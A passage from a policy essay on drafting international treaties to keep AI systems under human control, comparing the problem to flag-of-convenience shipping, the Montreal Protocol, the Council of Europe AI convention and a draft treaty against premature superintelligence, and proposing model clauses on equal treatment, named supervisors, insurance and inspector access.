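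An inspector therefore needs legal powers to choose whom to interview, which records to sample and when to order a stop. If access is voluntary, the company can also narrow the inspection after it has started. A law could still protect real trade secrets by sending the full report to a public authority and publishing a shorter one. Transluce's pilot has a similar arrangement, but the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board instead of a public authority.

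The published version should include the number of decisions per supervisor, the share of planted errors caught, and the time taken to stop the system. A competitor could learn very little from those figures about how to build a model, so a company would have a weak case for redacting them.

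## How to write a treaty that resists jurisdiction shopping

An inspector has no legal powers in another state unless that state agrees to them, usually by treaty. Treaties on shipping and the ozone layer already contain most of the clauses a drafter would need, but the AI treaty that governments have signed so far has almost none of them.

### What the Council of Europe convention covers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including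 at least three by Council of Europe member states.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) requires parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", but does not say that a human must do the overseeing. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other firms, a party can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU relies on its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the convention's unclear coverage of private firms makes the law less predictable.

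The convention has wide exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The European Commission (2025) explains that national defence is outside the convention altogether, in line with the organisation's statute. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively.

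A firm that wanted lighter rules could operate from a state outside the convention. The convention encourages parties to help non-party states act consistently with it, but does not require parties to hold systems from those states to any standard. A party can also leave on about three months' notice. But the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could add a protocol on human control without starting again.

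### Equal treatment for outsiders

Several maritime conventions contain a no-more-favourable-treatment clause, which requires parties to hold the ships of non-parties to the same standard as their own. The 1970s convention on pollution from ships and the later conventions on seafarers' training and labour all have one.

The clause binds only the parties to the treaty, and it governs how they treat a non-party's ships in their own ports. A non-party's ship has no treaty certificate for the inspector to accept, so the inspector has to check the ship itself. Its owner therefore has to meet the same standard and often faces a longer inspection. Staying out of the treaty saves money only on voyages between ports that don't apply it, as the shadow fleet's owners have found.

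For AI, each party would apply its human-control standard to every system supplied or used on its territory, whether or not the system's home state had joined. The EU's AI Act already does this for one market. A treaty would add a promise among the parties not to undercut each other's standards. Without that promise, one party could attract business by admitting systems from non-parties under looser requirements, and those systems might then spread to its neighbours.

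Since an AI system's supervisors may work in a state outside the treaty, an AI treaty also needs a clause on access.

### When the treaty takes effect

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 covers seafarers' pay, living conditions and hours of rest. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 30 states that had at least 33% of the world's gross tonnage between them. Liberia was the first to ratify, within four months. By early 2009 the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas, Panama and Norway had followed, and these five states had enough tonnage. The 30th state did not ratify until August 2012, and the convention entered into force a year later.

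Four of the first five states to ratify the convention were open registries, which critics had long accused of blocking labour standards. They had good reason to ratify, because their ships would face inspection in foreign ports anyway and a certificate from a party normally shortens that inspection. The convention also let them keep registering foreign-owned ships, whereas the failed 1986 convention on ship registration would have required national participation in the ships. A drafter who wants lenient registers to join should therefore regulate the AI systems they license and let them keep foreign customers.

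An AI treaty would also need to make its entry into force depend on the weight of the states that ratify it, as well as their number. The Council of Europe convention has no measure of weight, so the EU, Iceland, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring it into force by themselves. For a treaty that relies on access to markets, spending on AI services is a better measure than computing capacity, the obvious equivalent of tonnage. A few countries have most of the world's computing capacity, so a high threshold based on it would give them a veto. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used a measure similar to spending. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from states or regional bodies that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

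An invented example shows how large the group has to be. A firm sells in ten equal markets and earns 2 million a year in each before paying for human oversight, which costs 6 million a year however many markets it serves. If it complies, it keeps all ten markets and earns 14 million a year.

| Markets covered by the treaty | Profit if the firm refuses oversight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 million | Refuse |
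| 3 | 14 million | Either |
| 4 | 12 million | Comply |

The treaty starts to change the firm's behaviour once it covers more than 30% of the market. Cheaper oversight would lower that figure. If the firm can limit supervision to the systems it sells in countries that have joined the treaty, it may do so, and people in other countries will get no benefit.

A treaty that takes effect only once enough states have ratified it can be delayed for years. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Until then, states that are ready sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally among themselves.

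The amendment rule matters just as much because AI changes so fast. Under the main IMO conventions, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could delay a new test for human control by years.

### Trade with states that stay out

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined it, in stages. Its parties banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from these countries in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A third stage would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, but in 1993 the parties concluded that this was not feasible.

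Every UN member state has since joined. The trade limits gave states a reason to join, because those outside the treaty lost both customers and suppliers. But industry also developed substitutes, and richer parties paid poorer ones to switch to them, so the trade limits don't fully explain why states joined.

The same stages would suit AI. Parties could start by restricting chips and rented computing, then restrict AI services from non-parties. They should not go on to adopt the certification scheme's limits on goods made using AI, because those limits would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban on electronics cleaned with the wrong solvent.

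The Montreal Protocol also let a non-party avoid the trade limits if it could show that it followed the rules. An AI treaty needs this exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but would struggle to join because most states don't recognise it. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement that includes the United States.

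### Rankings, and who pays the inspector

The Paris group's flag rankings work partly because a formula produces them, so diplomats don't have to accuse one another. A treaty could include a similar formula in an annex and require the rankings to be published every year, so that a badly ranked state couldn't block them. The rankings should be based on inspections by other parties. The Council of Europe convention instead has each party report on its own efforts, and a lenient state will rarely rate itself poorly.

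Most states would also need private inspectors, as flag states do. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose an industry of them. Governments would set the required outcomes, then license and audit private regulators, and AI firms would have to hire one. Private regulators could work in many countries, and governments could recognise regulators licensed by other governments. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators might supervise.

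Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and let firms choose among them. This would give small states access to expertise they can't afford to employ. But some firms would look for the most lenient regulator, just as some shipowners shop for lenient surveyors. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this. The audits are only as good as the government conducting them, and if states recognise each other's licences, the weakest licensing state could set the standard for all. A treaty should therefore let each party audit the private regulator of any AI system operating in its territory, and stop recognising that regulator.

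Changing who pays auditors can help too. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. A second group of factories had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a common pool and subject to random checks. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, but a treaty could copy all of them.

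Courts have disagreed on whether a surveyor is liable for a bad inspection. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the liability of the Italian classification society that had certified the tanker *Erika*. A month earlier, a US appeals court had rejected Spain's claim against the American society that had certified the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank off Spain in 2002, because Spain hadn't shown recklessness. If a treaty doesn't settle when AI auditors are liable, they will prefer to be sued where the law is most favorable to them.

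### Someone who can stop the system, and someone who can pay

Maritime law already requires every shipping company to name a responsible person ashore who has direct access to its top managers. The rule is part of a safety management code that followed the 1987 *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, in which a British ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry blamed managers on shore as well as the crew. The code doesn't require that the named person have the power to stop a ship, so a human-control treaty has to add that power.

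The oil pollution conventions are designed to ensure that spill victims are paid. A tanker's registered owner is liable for a spill up to a limit, even without fault, and must insure any ship that carries more than 2,000 tons of oil. Ports must check the insurance of every such ship, including those from countries that haven't joined the conventions. Victims can claim directly against the insurer, which helps when the owner is a company whose only asset is the ship. An AI-run company with $50,000 in the bank would also be unable to pay a large claim. Compulsory insurance and direct claims would work there too, provided the treaty's parties approve the insurers.

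### Paying small states to raise their standards

A small state that earned as much from licensing AI as Liberia does from registering ships would be reluctant to turn customers away. China and India were similarly reluctant to join the Montreal Protocol because they did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

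*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) suggests a similar bargain for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States that gave up the nuclear bomb accepted inspections and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the help could be computing power and trained inspectors.

If a treaty paid states to close lenient registers, other states could also open one just to be paid for closing it. A fund should therefore pay for inspections that outsiders can verify, rather than for lost fees. No state appears to depend on fees from lenient AI licences yet, so help would cost less now than after such an industry had developed.

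### Three model clauses

The clauses below assume an annex that defines the systems covered and the human-control standard.

1. **Equal treatment.** Each party applies the same human-control standard to every covered system that is supplied or used on its territory, or aimed at people there. It makes no difference where the system was licensed, where its operator was formed, or whether those states have joined this treaty.
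2. **A person and a payer.** Every covered system has a named human being with the authority, access and time to stop it, and a named firm with the assets or insurance to pay for harm. If either is missing, the people and firms that control the operator are liable themselves.
3. **Access.** A licence counts only while inspectors from any party where the system operates can visit its supervisors, wherever they work, and test the system without notice. If the operator or a state refuses, all parties suspend the system and order hosting and payment companies on their territory to stop serving it.

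| Clause | Lenient register | AI-run company | Offshore operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Its licence gives no advantage in the parties' markets | It must meet the same standard as any other firm | It is covered even without an office or customers in a party, but may be hard to find |
| A person and a payer | It can't waive either role, though it may accept a figurehead | It can't fill the human role itself, and its controllers pay if a role is empty | Victims can collect only if the insurer or some assets are within reach |
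| Access | If it keeps inspectors out, its licences lose their value in every party | Tests can expose a supervisor who only signs | It loses hosting and payments in the parties, but can look for others elsewhere |

Suppose an AI-run company screens job applicants for employers in France. Its licence comes from a lenient state, and its two supervisors work in another country. Under the first clause, the company must meet the French standard despite its lenient licence. Under the second, it has to name one of the supervisors and show proof of insurance. French inspectors then ask to visit. If the supervisors' host country refuses, the company loses access to France and every other treaty party on the same day, and it would probably do better to move the supervisors to a country that allows visits.

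The access clause is the easiest to abuse, since a party could demand repeated visits to harass a rival's firms. Drafters could limit the number of visits each year and entitle operators to compensation for unjustified suspensions, as shipowners are entitled to compensation for undue delay in port.

A fraud operation that hosts its own system in a country outside the treaty and takes payment in cryptocurrency would escape all three clauses in practice. The first clause makes the operation unlawful, but no one in a member country provides it with a service that could be suspended.

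### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Some researchers have drafted treaties to stop AI that far exceeds human abilities, and these treat non-parties much more harshly. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have countries eliminate races between states and between companies to build dangerous AI. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction.

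The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre, which is a human-in-the-loop rule for training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

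States outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. These measures go far beyond the Montreal Protocol because the danger is far greater. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

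A provision drafted by Scher and colleagues would also be useful in a less drastic treaty than theirs. It covers a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states is responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory, so none can claim that only the others have to act. The same rule is needed when a ship, its remote centre, its software company and its port fall under four different states.

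The draft treaty's inspection rules are weaker. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approved unanimously. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their intelligence services to check compliance. Its surprise inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member of that convention has used one since it entered into force in 1997. Routine inspections, like those in ports, are more likely to happen because they are less of an accusation.

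### Why states are harder to bind than firms

Firms obey a foreign state's rules because they want something from that state, such as customers or a licence. A state that wants autonomous weapons for its own army needs neither, and may need nothing from the treaty's members.

A port inspector can't detain a foreign warship, or board one without permission. The labour and pollution conventions also exclude warships. In October 2012 Ghana held the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, in port at the request of an investment fund that Argentina owed money. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release it that December.

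A crewless naval vessel may not legally be a warship, because the law of the sea convention requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. But inspectors would gain little by establishing this, since ships that a government uses for non-commercial purposes also have immunity. A lenient state could also try to protect a private operator by declaring the operator's vessels to be in government service, so a treaty should define that service by what the vessel does.

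A state can still refuse to let a warship into its ports. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the American destroyer *USS Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand didn't need a right to inspect the ship, because it could refuse any ship it wasn't satisfied about. A state could do the same to vessels that can attack without human approval, though this might seriously damage its alliances. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand in 1986.

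Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where each of the 128 parties can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states wanted a binding treaty. Some objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate" instead, and governments have not decided whether the result will be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States is also reluctant to accept limits.

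In 1995, before most armies had lasers designed to blind people, the same convention added a protocol that prohibits them and forbids parties to transfer them to any state or armed group. A similar ban on transfers would make it harder for states that can't build autonomous weapons to get them, but it wouldn't stop the United States, Russia or China from building them.

Governments that lose patience with a forum can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. After talks under the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada led a separate process that produced a treaty in 1997. More than 160 states joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty. One dangerous state outside a weapons treaty can thus lead its neighbours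 to abandon it. A market treaty is less vulnerable to this because a firm that stays outside mostly loses sales.

### Three objections

**Sovereignty.** Governments may complain that a group of rich states would be writing rules for everyone else. Under the equal-treatment clause, though, each party regulates only activity that takes place on its own territory or is aimed at people there, and other states can set different rules at home. The access clause is more intrusive because foreign inspectors would enter private offices. The host state can refuse, but it will feel that it has little choice if the parties' markets are large enough. Giving small states votes on the standard and money to meet it would answer part of the complaint.

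**Trade law.** Trade restrictions may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally forbid members to discriminate between countries. Cihon and colleagues report that fear of conflict with the WTO has led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures. That caution seems excessive, because no state ever brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, and two cases show what a drafter has to do.

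The United States once banned shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles by essentially the same methods it used. WTO judges accepted the aim in 1998 but found the ban discriminatory, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. They upheld a later version that accepted equally effective methods. In another WTO case, Antigua, which hosted online casinos, challenged American bans on internet gambling. The judges accepted in 2005 that the bans protected public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it also applied them to American companies taking online bets on horse races. An AI treaty should therefore accept equivalent forms of human control, offer talks to every affected state, and hold domestic and foreign firms to the same rule.

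**Great-power refusal.** Powerful states can defeat a rule even when it is legal. In 2012 the EU began to charge all airlines, including foreign ones, for carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. The EU's top court had upheld the law, but China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law to shield American ones. By November the EU had announced it would suspend the charge for intercontinental flights. The United States or China could put similar pressure on a state that blocked one of their AI companies.

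Weakening a treaty's text to bring in powerful states may not help. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators left most legal duties out of the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States has since left twice. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting the subject into separate treaties, so that a powerful state can, for example, accept rules on testing weapons while refusing limits on their use.

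A treaty on commercial AI can start without the great powers, because their companies will still want to sell to its members. The EU's retreat on airlines suggests that the first members should include several large markets and agree in advance to respond together if one of them faces retaliation. Starting without the great powers won't work for superintelligence, because either the United States or China could build it alone. A weapons treaty that starts this way won't disarm a great power, but it can still bind the many states that buy their weapons from others.
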